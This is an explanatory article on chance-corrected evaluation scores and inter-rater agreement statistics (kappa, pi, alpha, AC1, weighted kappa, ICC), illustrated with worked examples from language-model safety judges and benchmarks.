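# Chance-corrected evaluation scores and ceilings set by agreement among graders

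## Why a raw evaluation score needs a floor and a ceiling

People who evaluate language models often rescale raw scores so that the score expected from guessing (the floor) becomes 0 and the best score they think attainable (the ceiling) becomes 1. When they are testing a grader, they often base the ceiling on how well human graders agree with one another. The practice matters most when grading requires judgment, such as deciding whether a model's response is harmful.

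In a typical safety evaluation, testers give a model a set of prompts, grade each response as harmful or harmless, and report the share in one category. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a "harmless response rate", the share of prompts on which the response did not facilitate the harm requested. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% across 16 policy areas and seven languages, without a system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator can place ahead of a conversation). An earlier model, Claude Opus 5, scored 96.34%.

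These percentages depend on the grading as well as on the model. Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative. Most of the gap between the two models came from prompts about illegal drugs. Many of the failed responses to these prompts actively discouraged drug use, but failed because they also included procedural detail. A more lenient grader would have passed some of them, raising the rate with no change in the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), whose main metric is the share of responses and actions that OpenAI's safety policies do not disallow, warns that policies, graders and datasets change over time. Readers should therefore generally not compare its scores with those on older cards.

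### How a response gets its label

An item is one thing to grade, usually one model response. A grader is a person or a model that labels or rates items.

For *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark covering South Asian languages, eighteen bilingual annotators sorted 3,000 responses, 5% of the total, into safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous. They followed written guidelines with definitions and examples. More than one person labelled a subset of the responses so that the researchers could measure agreement, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels. For judgments at full scale, the researchers used the language model GPT-4o and gave it the same instructions as the annotators.

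The main reason to use a model as a grader is to save time and money. RAND, a research organisation, tested several model grader setups and found that a simple one, built on a single rubric (a written set of grading criteria), sometimes matched or beat non-expert human graders. It took less than a thousandth of the time and money they needed.

But labels from model judges can be wrong, and two models can interpret the same instructions differently. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same responses and questions. On a set dominated by advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most responses unsafe, with the explanation that a language model should not give such advice. The other five models did not share that view. An evaluator who picked Haiku would therefore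 have reported a far higher rate of unsafe output than one who picked any of the others. A good record on standard test sets does not guarantee reliable labels either. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), judges did on average only slightly better than a coin flip on the strange text that adversarial attacks produce.

Evaluators test a language model grader by comparing its labels with those of other graders, normally people, on the same sample of items. "Judge" here means a language model grader being tested in this way.

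When several people label each item, evaluators usually merge their labels into one pooled label by taking the majority, median or mean. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, describe this as common practice in studies of judges for software engineering, and object that researchers then treat the pooled label as the single right answer. Merging discards some information. With three graders and a majority rule, the pooled label is "harmful" whether two graders flagged the response or all three did.

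### Four rates

Prevalence is the share of items that are truly harmful. A grader's flag rate is the share that the grader labels harmful. The two are easy to confuse, and a published "rate of harmful responses" is normally a flag rate. It equals the prevalence only if the number of harmless items the grader flags is the same as the number of harmful items the grader misses.

A grader's true-positive rate is the share of harmful items that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) argues for reporting the two rates separately because a single accuracy figure changes whenever the mix of good and bad items changes, even if the grader behaves exactly as before. Each rate covers only one class of item, so a change in the mix doesn't affect it.

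A real check shows all four. For *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry memories between tasks, a human annotator went over 855 responses that a judge had already labelled. The human found 83 unsafe. The judge had flagged 79 of those, along with 35 of the 772 that the human found safe. If the human was right every time, then:

- prevalence was 83 in 855, or 9.7%;
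- the judge's flag rate was 114 in 855, or 13.3%;
- its true-positive rate was 79 in 83, or 95%;
- its false-positive rate was 35 in 772, or 4.5%.

The judge and the human gave the same label to 95% of the responses, but the judge's count of unsafe responses was more than a third too high. There were so many harmless responses that even a small error rate among them produced many false alarms.

A judge can also understate harm. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) checked its judge against humans on 100 responses that the judge had called unsafe and 100 that it had called safe. Humans agreed with the judge on 93% of the 200, but 13 of the 14 disagreements were harmful responses that the judge had called safe. Both this judge and the previous one had agreement rates in the nineties, so the rate alone doesn't show whether a judge overstates or understates harm.

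### One table of 1,000 responses

All of these calculations took the human's label as the truth. Often an evaluator has only two sets of labels and no good reason to treat either as the truth. In an invented example, graders A and B each read the same 1,000 responses. Grader A flags 200 as harmful, and grader B flags 140, including 120 that A also flags.

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
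| **A flags** | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| **A does not flag** | 20 | 780 | 800 |
| **Total** | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Subtraction gives the remaining cells: 80 responses that only A flags, 20 that only B flags and 780 that neither flags. Observed agreement is the share of items on which the two graders give the same label. Here it is (120 + 780) / 1,000, or 90%.

The totals give the flag rates, 20% for A and 14% for B, but not the prevalence of harm. Prevalence is 12% if a response is harmful only when both graders flag it and 22% if one flag is enough, and both graders may have missed harm among the 780 responses that neither flagged. Error rates also depend on whose labels are treated as the truth. With A as the reference, B has a true-positive rate of 60% (120 of 200) and a false-positive rate of 2.5% (20 of 800). With B as the reference, A has a true-positive rate of 86% (120 of 140) and a false-positive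 rate of 9.3% (80 of 860). The table is equally consistent with B missing two-fifths of the harm and with B being right while A flags too many responses.

Most of the 90% agreement also comes from the 780 responses that neither grader flags. Of the 220 responses that at least one grader flags, the two agree on 120 (55%).

A third grader, C, who labels every response harmless without reading it would agree with B on 860 responses out of 1,000. Grader A, who read all of them, agrees with B on 900, only 40 more, even though C would never catch a harmful response. Jarmak describes the extreme case, in which two graders who pass everything agree 100% of the time and are useless. Something close to this happens in practice. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated the advice responses into five other languages, the judge Command-A gave matching safety verdicts across languages almost 99% of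 the time, but its agreement after a correction for chance was 0.09, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect.

### The rescaling formula

A floor is the score expected from a grader who ignores the content of the items. It differs from test to test, even when the raw scores look alike. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark about industrial machines, has one question format in which random guessing scores 0.5 on average and another in which it scores 0.25. A model that scores 0.5 has done no better than guessing on the first format, but has shown real, if modest, ability on the second.

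The ceiling is the score that the evaluator treats as the best attainable. For questions with a known right answer, it is a perfect score. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) uses this ceiling, subtracting the chance level from a model's accuracy and dividing the result by the distance from chance to 100%. This rescaling turns the two 0.5s into 0 and 0.33. Cohen's kappa, a widely used measure of agreement between two graders, has the same form.

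For a judge, a ceiling of 100% is harder to defend. The judge has to match human graders, and human graders don't fully match one another. If two careful people give the same label to 80% of the items, then a judge that reproduced the first person's labels perfectly would still agree with the second on only 80%. So evaluators may put the human figure in place of the perfect one, and the general formula is:

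**rescaled score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)**

Take a judge that agrees with humans on 71% of items. A tossed coin would agree with them on 50%, whatever labels they had given, so let the floor be 50%. The humans agree with one another on 80%, so let that be the ceiling. The judge is 21 points above the floor and the humans are 30 points above it, and 21/30 = 0.70. The judge has covered 70% of the distance from coin-tossing to human agreement. (That's a different thing from being right about 70% of the items, and the two are easy to confuse when both figures sit near 0.7.)

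A rescaled score of 0 means the judge agrees with the humans no better than a grader who ignores the content. A score of 1 means it agrees with them as well as they agree with one another. A negative score means it does worse than the grader who ignores the content. With the same floor and ceiling, a judge that agreed with humans on 35% of items would get −0.5. Over a large sample, a negative score points to a systematic error, such as a judge that applies a criterion backwards or a script that swaps the two labels. *FactoryBench* keeps negative values in its averages so that performance worse than guessing stays visible.

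A score above 1 means that the judge agrees with the humans more closely than they agree with one another. *Chain of Risk* (2026), for example, reports a check in which three people and two model judges rated the severity of harm from 1 to 5 on a balanced sample of 80 cases. For final responses, pairs of humans gave exactly the same rating 84.3% of the time, and a judge and a human did so 86.7% of the time. Picking one of the five ratings at random would match 20% of the time. With that as the floor and human agreement as the ceiling, the judges score 1.04. A score above 1 need not mean more accurate judgments, as He and colleagues caution about the score they built for judges in the same way, with random scoring at 0 and human agreement at 1.

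Small samples also make scores near 1 hard to interpret. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge agreed with human annotators in 86.7% of 180 comparisons, and the humans agreed with one another in 88.9% of 90. With a floor of 50%, the agreement expected from coin tosses, the judge's rescaled score is 0.94. If the humans had disagreed in two more of their 90 comparisons, the score would have been 1.

On a single test with one floor and one ceiling, rescaling can't change which of two judges scores higher, because it subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same number. It can, however, affect how good each judge looks and how results compare between tests. If the humans in the earlier example had agreed on 75% of items instead of 80%, the judge with 71% would have scored 0.84 instead of 0.70 with exactly the same labels. If the humans' agreement had only matched the floor,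 the denominator would be zero and there would be no rescaled score.

The evaluator therefore has to defend two choices with little settled convention to rely on. NIST, the US standards institute, observes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid evaluations are only beginning to emerge. The first choice is what counts as chance. A coin would agree with grader B on about 500 of the 1,000 responses and the rubber stamp would agree on 860, though both ignore the content. The second is whether to treat agreement among graders as a limit on how well a judge can do. James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus* that other researchers have advised against this reading.

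## What counts as chance

Evaluators mostly choose among three chance baselines. The first is the score from guessing with every label equally likely. The second is the score from giving every item the most common label. The third is the score from assigning labels at random while flagging the same share of items as the judge does.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and that a judge flags 100 responses and gives 920 the right label. It must have caught 60 of the harmful responses, missed 40 and flagged 40 harmless ones by mistake. A coin would be right on half of the responses. A rubber stamp that marks everything harmless would be right on 900. Someone who flagged a random 10% would be right on 10 of the harmful responses and 810 of the harmless ones, or 820 in all. With the ceiling at 100%, the same judge gets three very different scores:

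| Grader who ignores the content | Floor | Judge's rescaled score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 42/50 = 0.84 |
| Marks everything harmless | 90% | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| Flags a random 10% | 82% | 10/18 = 0.56 |

The three floors all come from a grader who flags a share *q* of items without reading them. When 10% of items are harmful, this grader is right on 0.1*q* + 0.9(1 − *q*) of the total, which simplifies to 0.9 − 0.8*q*. Setting *q* to 0.5, 0 and 0.1 gives floors of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.82.

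Which one to use depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The coin suits a test whose designer has balanced the answers, so that no label is a better bet than another. The commonest label suits an evaluator who wants to know whether the judge produces more correct labels than no judge at all. Random flags at the judge's own rate show whether the judge's flags land on harmful responses more often than the same number of flags scattered blindly. (Cohen's kappa uses this last floor.)

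The last floor also depends on the judge. A judge that flagged only 20 responses, all of them harmful, would also be right on 92%, but its floor would be 88.4% and its rescaled score 0.31. So if each judge has its own floor, rescaling can change which of two judges scores higher.

When harm is rare, using the accuracy of always guessing the most common label as the floor can make a useful judge look worthless. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which violate a policy. Judge A is right on 85% and judge B on 90%, but always answering "no violation" would be right on 91.7%. Against that floor, A scores about −0.84 and B about −0.27. Yet A caught 63 of the 83 violations and B caught 47, while always answering "no violation" would catch none.

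Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy instead, which averages the share of harmful items and the share of harmless items that a judge labels correctly. It ranks judges in the same order as Youden's J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. A grader who ignores the content flags harmful and harmless items at the same rate, so its expected J is 0 whatever that rate is, and the evaluator doesn't have to pick a floor. A scores higher than B on J (0.61 to 0.49), although B scores higher on accuracy, both raw and rescaled with each judge's own flag rate (0.42 to 0.38). But J gives the two error rates equal weight, so an evaluator who especially needs to avoid false alarms might still prefer B, which raised 69 to A's 133.

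### Tests with different numbers of options

A model that scores 40% on four-option questions and 60% on two-option questions does equally well on both after correcting for chance. Guessing alone gives 25% on four options and 50% on two, so the model earns 15 of the 75 percentage points available above chance on the four-option questions and 10 of the 50 on the two-option questions. Both rescaled scores are 0.20.

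Suppose a model can answer 20% of the questions correctly without guessing and picks uniformly at random on the rest. With four options per question, it scores 20% plus a quarter of the remaining 80%, or 40%. With two options, it scores 20% plus half of the remaining 80%, or 60%. Rescaling to correct for chance recovers the 20% in both cases.

Without the correction, an average over several formats depends on how many options the questions have. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) therefore rescales the scores on each of its three question formats before averaging, with floors of 1/3, 1/3 and 1/2. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, makes the correction question by question. A right answer earns 1, and a wrong answer to a question with *K* options earns −1/(*K* − 1), which is −1/3 for four options and −1 for two. Uniform guessing therefore scores zero on average.

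The correction assumes that a model either identifies the right answer or guesses at random. A model that always ruled out two wrong options out of four and guessed between the others would average 50%, which rescales to 0.33, although it could not identify any of the answers outright. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) addresses this by pooling the options of several questions. Five four-option questions then share 20 candidates, and the chance of guessing each answer correctly falls from 1/4 to 1/20. A model that recognises the right answer can still pick it, but one that chose it as the least implausible of four may now pick an answer that belongs to another question. The paper calls the resulting loss of accuracy the "elimination credit".

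The score expected from random guessing can depend on how the guesser chooses. Each malware question in *CyberSOCEval* (2025) has nine options, and a model gets credit only for selecting the exact set of correct ones. A guesser who first picks at random how many options to select, and then which ones, is right about 0.6% of the time. One who always selects a single option at random, also without reading the questions, is right 4.3% of the time, because nearly 39% of the questions have exactly one correct option.

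### Three uses of the correction

The best-known use was on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models that the AI company Hugging Face started in 2023. Version 2, released in June 2024, rescaled each score so that random guessing scored 0 and the maximum was 100, then averaged the results across six benchmarks. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* gives the example of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four options, where a raw 60% becomes 46.67. On tests where the model writes its own answer, such as competition mathematics, the guessing baseline was 0, so scores did not change.

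The correction changed which benchmarks looked hardest. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that on raw averages the two hardest were the mathematics test and MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with ten options. After rescaling, the two hardest were the mathematics test and GPQA, since most models did little better than guessing on GPQA. The correction also changed each benchmark's weight in the average, because one raw point on a two-option test became two points while one raw point in mathematics stayed one.

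The leaderboard had stopped taking submissions by 13 March 2025. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), its creators called it obsolete because its six benchmarks did not test the reasoning and agentic abilities that models were gaining. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page lists it as an archived project that evaluated more than 11,000 models. *La Leaderboard* (2025), which ranks models on Spanish varieties and the languages of Spain and Latin America, uses the same formula.

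Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, apply the correction to a model's agreement with itself. They ask a model to produce something with a given property, such as an invalid example of a concept, and then ask the same model whether the output has it. Ten of their twelve tests are yes/no questions, with a chance level of 1/2. The other two are multiple-choice, with chance levels of 1/5 and 1/4.

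That floor is right for a model that answers yes or no at random, but too low for one that tends to say yes. In all ten yes/no tests, "yes" is the consistent answer, so a model that always said yes would score a perfect 1. Setting the floor at the score from always giving the most common correct answer wouldn't help, because the floor would then be 100%, leaving no distance to measure. The tests would need items for which the right answer is no. Mancoridis and Hitzig list this "endorsement bias" among their limitations. It bears on their main finding, that more self-consistent models also repeat more of the medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, because some of the measured consistency may just be a tendency to say yes.

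Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025), in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, rescale F1 instead of accuracy. They train classifiers to spot distorted patterns of thinking in people's accounts of their problems. F1 for a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of items assigned to the class that belong to it) and recall (the share of items belonging to the class that are assigned to it). Weighted F1 is the average of the class F1 scores, weighted by class size.

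One way to set the floor is to score random labels drawn in the same proportions as the reference labels. If a class makes up a share *a* of the items, its expected precision and recall are both *a*, so its F1 is also *a*. For three classes with shares *a*, *b* and *c*, the average F1 weighted by class size is *a*² + *b*² + *c*². In the worked example, with 10% harmful and 90% harmless items, the floor would be 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82. This matches the third floor in the table only because that judge's flag rate equals the prevalence of harmful items.

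The correction reordered the results for four versions of one dataset, which differed in the texts dropped as ambiguous. For classifiers trained on the original human labels to detect whether any distortion was present, the highest raw F1 was 0.813, but it became 0.475 after rescaling, the lowest of the four. Another version's 0.770 became 0.481. These figures imply floors of about 0.64 and 0.56, so the version with the higher raw score had the more lopsided mix of labels.

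A classifier can get a positive score on this scale without using its input. In the worked example, marking everything harmless gives a weighted F1 of 0.853, which is higher than random labels score and rescales to 0.18.

### Scores below chance

Hugging Face's code set any score below the floor to 0. This avoids negative scores, which make no sense as a measure of knowledge, but it biases averages upward. A pure guesser on 100 four-option items gets 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of 4.3. After rescaling, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.058. Positive scores from lucky runs normally cancel negative scores from unlucky ones. Setting the negative scores to 0 removes this cancellation and raises the guesser's average to about 0.023.

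This bias is small, but averaging over more subtasks doesn't reduce it. On 2,400 four-option items scored as a single test, clipping at 0 would give a guesser an expected score of about 0.005. If the evaluator splits the same items into 24 subtasks of 100 and clips each subtask's score before averaging, the expected score rises to 0.023. The leaderboard clipped each subtask separately. Clipping each item separately would undo the correction, because each right answer would score 1 and each wrong answer 0, making the average equal to the raw accuracy.

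Clipping can also decide a ranking. In an example from Hugging Face, model A scores 0 on a test with written answers and 52 on a two-option test, while model B scores 10 and 40. The raw averages are 26 for A and 25 for B. Hugging Face presents this ranking as misleading, because both two-option scores are about what guessing would give, and says that rescaling reverses it. However, the leaderboard's formula turns A's 52 into 4 and B's 40 into −20, which leaves A ahead with an average of 2 to B's −5. B moves ahead only when clipping changes its −20 to 0, which raises its average to 5.

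Whether B's 40 is just bad luck depends on the length of the test. A guesser scores 40% or less about 3% of the time on 100 two-option questions, and almost never on 1,000. A model that scores this far below chance on a long test must be able to tell the options apart to avoid the right one so reliably. Keeping negative scores, as *MuseBench* does, lets an evaluator notice this.

One negative score in the consistency tests is probably noise. Models were told to write incomplete reasoning and then had to recognise that it was incomplete. Their average agreement was 0.46, which rescales to −0.08 with a standard error of 0.05, so it is hard to distinguish from chance. Mistral Large's score for recognising its own invalid examples was −0.44, with a standard error of 0.18, which is probably not noise. It accepted only 28% of the examples it had written to be invalid as invalid. Either it often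 wrote valid examples by mistake or it was biased against calling its own work invalid. Clipping the score to 0 would have hidden this pattern.

How clearly a negative score indicates reversed labels depends on the floor. If the judge's labels in the worked example were reversed, it would be right on 8% of responses instead of 92%. With the coin as the floor, its score would fall from 0.84 to −0.84. Youden's J would fall from 0.56 to −0.56, and Collot and colleagues note that flipping the output corrects a negative J. With the judge's own flag rate as the floor, the score would be only −0.12, because the judge would appear to flag 900 of the 1,000 responses, and random flagging at that rate would be right on only 18%. With the most common label as the floor, a negative score may not indicate a reversal at all, as judges A and B showed.

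Scores sometimes fall below chance because the reference labels are wrong. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025), 117 people answered questions from nine benchmarks. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, they matched the official label on 45% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing, which gives a chance-corrected score of −0.10. With roughly 300 trials per benchmark, that shortfall could be due to chance. Individual items are better evidence of faulty labels. For example, participants rated the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" 69.4 out of 100 for supportiveness on average, but the benchmark labels it "unsupportive".

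## The statistics that measure agreement

Graders A and B gave the same label to 90% of the 1,000 responses in the running table. Widely used agreement coefficients turn that 90% into anything from 0.646 to 0.861. All of them share one form, which is the rescaling formula with the ceiling at perfect agreement:

**coefficient = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)**

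Expected agreement is the agreement that a stated model of chance predicts. Observed agreement is 0.90 for every coefficient, so their values differ only because they use different models of chance.

| Coefficient | What "chance" means | Expected agreement | Value |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Bennett's S | Both graders toss a coin | 0.500 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | Each grader flags at random, at their own flag rate | 0.716 | 0.648 |
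| Scott's pi | Both graders flag at random, at their average flag rate | 0.718 | 0.646 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | As for pi, with a correction for small samples | 0.718 | 0.646 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Graders guess on some items and are right on the rest | 0.282 | 0.861 |

### Five models of chance

**Bennett's S** assumes that every label is equally likely. With two labels, expected agreement is 0.50, so S is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.80. With *K* labels, expected agreement is 1/*K*, so adding labels that nobody uses raises the score. If the guidelines had offered A and B four labels, as the *IndicSafe* guidelines did, and A and B had still made the same choices, expected agreement would have fallen to 0.25 and S would have risen to 0.87. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, trace this objection to a 1955 paper by William Scott.

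**Cohen's kappa** calculates chance agreement from each grader's observed flag rate. Grader A flags 20% of the responses and grader B flags 14%. If they flagged responses independently at random at those rates, they would both flag 0.20 × 0.14 = 2.8% of the responses and both pass 0.80 × 0.86 = 68.8%. Expected agreement is the sum, 0.716. Observed agreement is 0.900, so kappa is (0.900 − 0.716) / (1 − 0.716) = 0.184 / 0.284, or 0.648.

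**Scott's pi** calculates expected agreement by assuming that both graders flag items at the average of their two rates. In the running table, that average is 17%, so expected agreement is 0.17² + 0.83² = 0.718 and pi is 0.646. Pi is never higher than kappa, and the two are equal only when both graders use each label equally often. With two labels, pi's expected agreement exceeds kappa's by half the square of the difference in flag rates, which is 0.0018 here.

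The choice between kappa and pi matters more when one grader is much stricter. Suppose A flags 400 of 1,000 responses and B flags only 100, all of which A also flags. They agree on 70%, kappa is 0.29 and pi is 0.20. Kappa is higher because two graders with such different flag rates would agree less often by chance, so kappa subtracts less for chance agreement. This is odd if the graders are meant to be interchangeable and follow the same guidelines, because the difference in their flag rates is then part of their disagreement. Artstein and Poesio report that the choice of statistic can determine whether the same data falls above or below 0.67, a common threshold for acceptable reliability.

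**Krippendorff's alpha** rearranges the same formula as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Expected disagreement is the chance that two labels differ when drawn without replacement from all 2,000 labels in the running table (340 "harmful" and 1,660 "harmless"). That chance is 28.2%, and the observed disagreement is 10.0%, so alpha is 1 − 0.100/0.282, or 0.646. Scott's pi uses the same calculation but draws with replacement.

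With 2,000 labels this changes only the fourth decimal place, but it can matter in a small sample. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example of two observers judging ten items, where alpha is 0.095 and pi on the same labels is 0.048. As the sample grows, alpha approaches pi, because both pool the graders' labels. James mistakenly describes alpha for two graders as equivalent to Cohen's kappa.

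**Gwet's AC1** defines chance agreement differently from the other four coefficients, which use the agreement expected if no label depended on the response. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argues that graders guess only on items whose answer they don't know and get the rest right. Chance agreement is then the share of all items on which at least one grader guesses and the two labels still match.

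With two labels, a guess produces a match half the time. Nobody can observe how often graders guess, so Gwet approximates it from their average flag rate *p*. A label that is "harmful" with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 when labels are assigned by coin toss. Gwet divides the variance by this maximum and uses the result, 4*p*(1 − *p*), as the share of items that involve a guess. In the running table, this share is 4 × 0.17 × 0.83 = 0.564. Half of these guesses produce a match, so expected agreement is 0.282 and AC1 is 0.618 / 0.718, or 0.861.

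This estimate of guessing doesn't fit the running table well. If 56% of the responses had involved a guess, and half of those guesses had produced a mismatch, A and B would have disagreed on 28% of responses, but they disagreed on 10%. In Gwet's model only guesses can cause a disagreement, so 10% disagreement implies that guesses affected 20% of the responses and that 10% were lucky matches. The reliability Gwet wants to estimate would then be (0.90 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 0.89. AC1 comes closer to that than S, pi or kappa, consistent with Gwet's proof that it has the smallest bias of the four under this model.

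AC1's weakness is that its model does not allow for two graders who are both certain but disagree because they define harm differently. An evaluator who suspects this has little reason to prefer AC1.

### Why the values are not interchangeable

With two labels, the expected agreements used in pi and AC1 always add up to 1 (here 0.718 and 0.282). Both are 0.5 when the graders flag half the items. As one label becomes more common, the expected agreement rises for pi and falls for AC1, so the coefficients diverge when harm is rare. For the same reason, pi is never higher than S, which is never higher than AC1.

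Vach and Gerke, as cited in *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), stress that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model and so estimates a different quantity, though some researchers treat AC1 as a repaired kappa. The difference matters in practice because many people translate coefficients into words with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On that scale, as Klein (2018) describes it in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement and 0.81 or more is "almost perfect". An evaluator could therefore call the agreement between A and B substantial or almost perfect, depending on whether they chose kappa or AC1, even though the labels are the same. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against applying the scale to AC1.

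Even for kappa, the verbal labels don't account for sampling error. On 1,000 responses, the kappa of 0.648 has a standard error of about 0.03. Klein describes a procedure by Gwet that chooses the highest label for which the probability that kappa falls in that label's range or above exceeds 95%. The probability that kappa is above 0.61 is only about 88%, so the agreement between A and B would be labeled "moderate". Relative to the standard error, the difference of 0.002 between kappa and pi is negligible here, but the difference of 0.21 between kappa and AC1 is not.

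Like S, AC1 can be raised by adding labels that no grader uses. For *K* labels, its expected agreement is the sum of each label's share times one minus that share, divided by *K* − 1, so each unused label lowers the expected agreement by making the divisor larger. If A and B had four labels available and used two, AC1 would rise from 0.861 to 0.890, while kappa, pi and alpha would not change. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that AC1's expected agreement can never exceed 0.5, even if some of the graders label completely at random.

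The coefficients also differ when both graders give every item the same label. Expected agreement for kappa is then 1, so its formula divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined, while AC1 is 1. *ragR* (2026), a software package for testing systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, reports both coefficients and mentions this difference. A defined value is convenient for software, but a sample in which neither grader flags anything can't show whether they would spot harm.

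### Many graders and missing labels

With three or more graders, agreement is usually measured by counting pairs, because "the share of items on which they agree" no longer has one obvious meaning. If two of three graders flag a response, one of the three pairs agrees, so the response contributes 1/3 to observed agreement. Fleiss' kappa averages this share over all items and calculates expected agreement from all the graders' pooled labels. Artstein and Poesio, and also Klein, point out that Fleiss' kappa generalises Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa, despite its name.

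Suppose that grader C, who labels everything harmless without reading it, joins A and B. All three agree on the 780 responses that nobody flags. On the other 220, exactly one of the three pairs of graders agrees. Observed agreement is therefore 0.78 + 0.22/3 = 0.853, not much below the original 0.90. The pooled flag rate falls to 340 in 3,000, or 11.3%, which gives an expected agreement of 0.799. Fleiss' kappa is a poor 0.27, compared with a respectable 0.646 for A and B alone. Because one useless grader can lower the value this much, it's worth computing Cohen's kappa for each pair as well. Here it is 0 for both pairs that include C, which shows that C is the source of the problem.

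Fleiss' kappa uses only the number of graders who chose each label for each item, so it suits crowdsourced labels, where different people grade different items. Cohen's kappa and its extensions also require a record of which grader gave each label, because they use each grader's flag rate.

Krippendorff's alpha also allows the number of labels per item to vary. Krippendorff illustrates this with four observers who rate 12 items from 1 to 5, with 7 of the 48 possible values missing. One item has only a single value, which is excluded because there is no other value to compare it with. Each of the remaining 40 values counts once, however many others there are for the same item. Alpha for these data is 0.743 if any two different values count as a full disagreement.

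Klein shows that kappa, pi, S and AC1 can also handle missing labels if observed agreement is measured on the items that at least two graders labelled and flag rates are estimated from every available label. Klein cites evidence that, when labels are missing completely at random, this method is less biased than discarding incomplete items, but knew of no study of other cases. Graders of harmful content may well skip the responses they find most disturbing or hardest to decide. If they do, all these statistics describe agreement on the items that people were willing to grade, which could be higher than agreement on the whole set.

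### A five-point harm scale

So far a disagreement has counted as a disagreement, however large it was. That makes little sense if graders rate harm from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severe), since 4 against 5 is a much smaller difference than 1 against 5. Here are ten invented responses, rated by three new graders:

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
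| **Grader D** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| **Grader E** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Grader F** | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Graders E and F each match D on six responses, and they use each rating equally often. Ordinary kappa is therefore 0.50 for both. But E is never more than one point away from D, while F gives a 5 to a response that D considers harmless.

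Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Linear weights make the penalty proportional to the distance between two ratings, and quadratic weights make it proportional to the square of the distance. The coefficient is 1 minus the ratio of the average observed penalty to the average penalty expected by chance. E differs from D by one point on four of ten responses, so the average distance between their ratings is 0.4. If their ratings were paired at random, it would be 1.6. Linearly weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.4/1.6, or 0.75. For squared distances the averages are 0.4 and 4.0, so quadratically weighted kappa is 0.90.

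| Agreement with grader D | Grader E | Grader F |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kappa, unweighted | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kappa, linear weights | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Kappa, quadratic weights | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Alpha, squared distances | 0.90 | 0.47 |

Alpha handles ordered ratings in the same way, through a distance function that sets how much each disagreement counts. Krippendorff's five-value data give an alpha of 0.743 when all disagreements count equally, 0.815 when the values are treated as ranks, and 0.849 when they are treated as equally spaced numbers. For ranks, the distance between two values depends on how many ratings fall between them. An alpha of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the distance function.

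Squared distances also treat every step on the scale as equally important. If an evaluator will later label every response rated 3 or more as harmful, only the step from 2 to 3 affects the label. E scores very well on the scale, but with that cut-off it flags seven of the ten responses, while D flags six. In this case, the evaluator should also convert the ratings to labels and measure agreement on those.

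### Numerical ratings

When ratings are numbers, perhaps with fractions, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It divides the variation in ratings into three parts: real differences between items, differences in how high each grader rates on average, and everything else. For the rating of a single grader,

**ICC = item variance / (item variance + grader variance + residual variance)**

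For D and E, the estimated variances are 2.00 for items, 0.07 for graders and 0.13 for the residual. The ICC is 2.00/2.20, or 0.91, close to the quadratically weighted kappa of 0.90. Averaging the ratings of *k* graders partly cancels out their individual differences, so the grader and residual variances are divided by *k*. The ICC for the mean of D and E is therefore 2.00/2.10, or 0.95.

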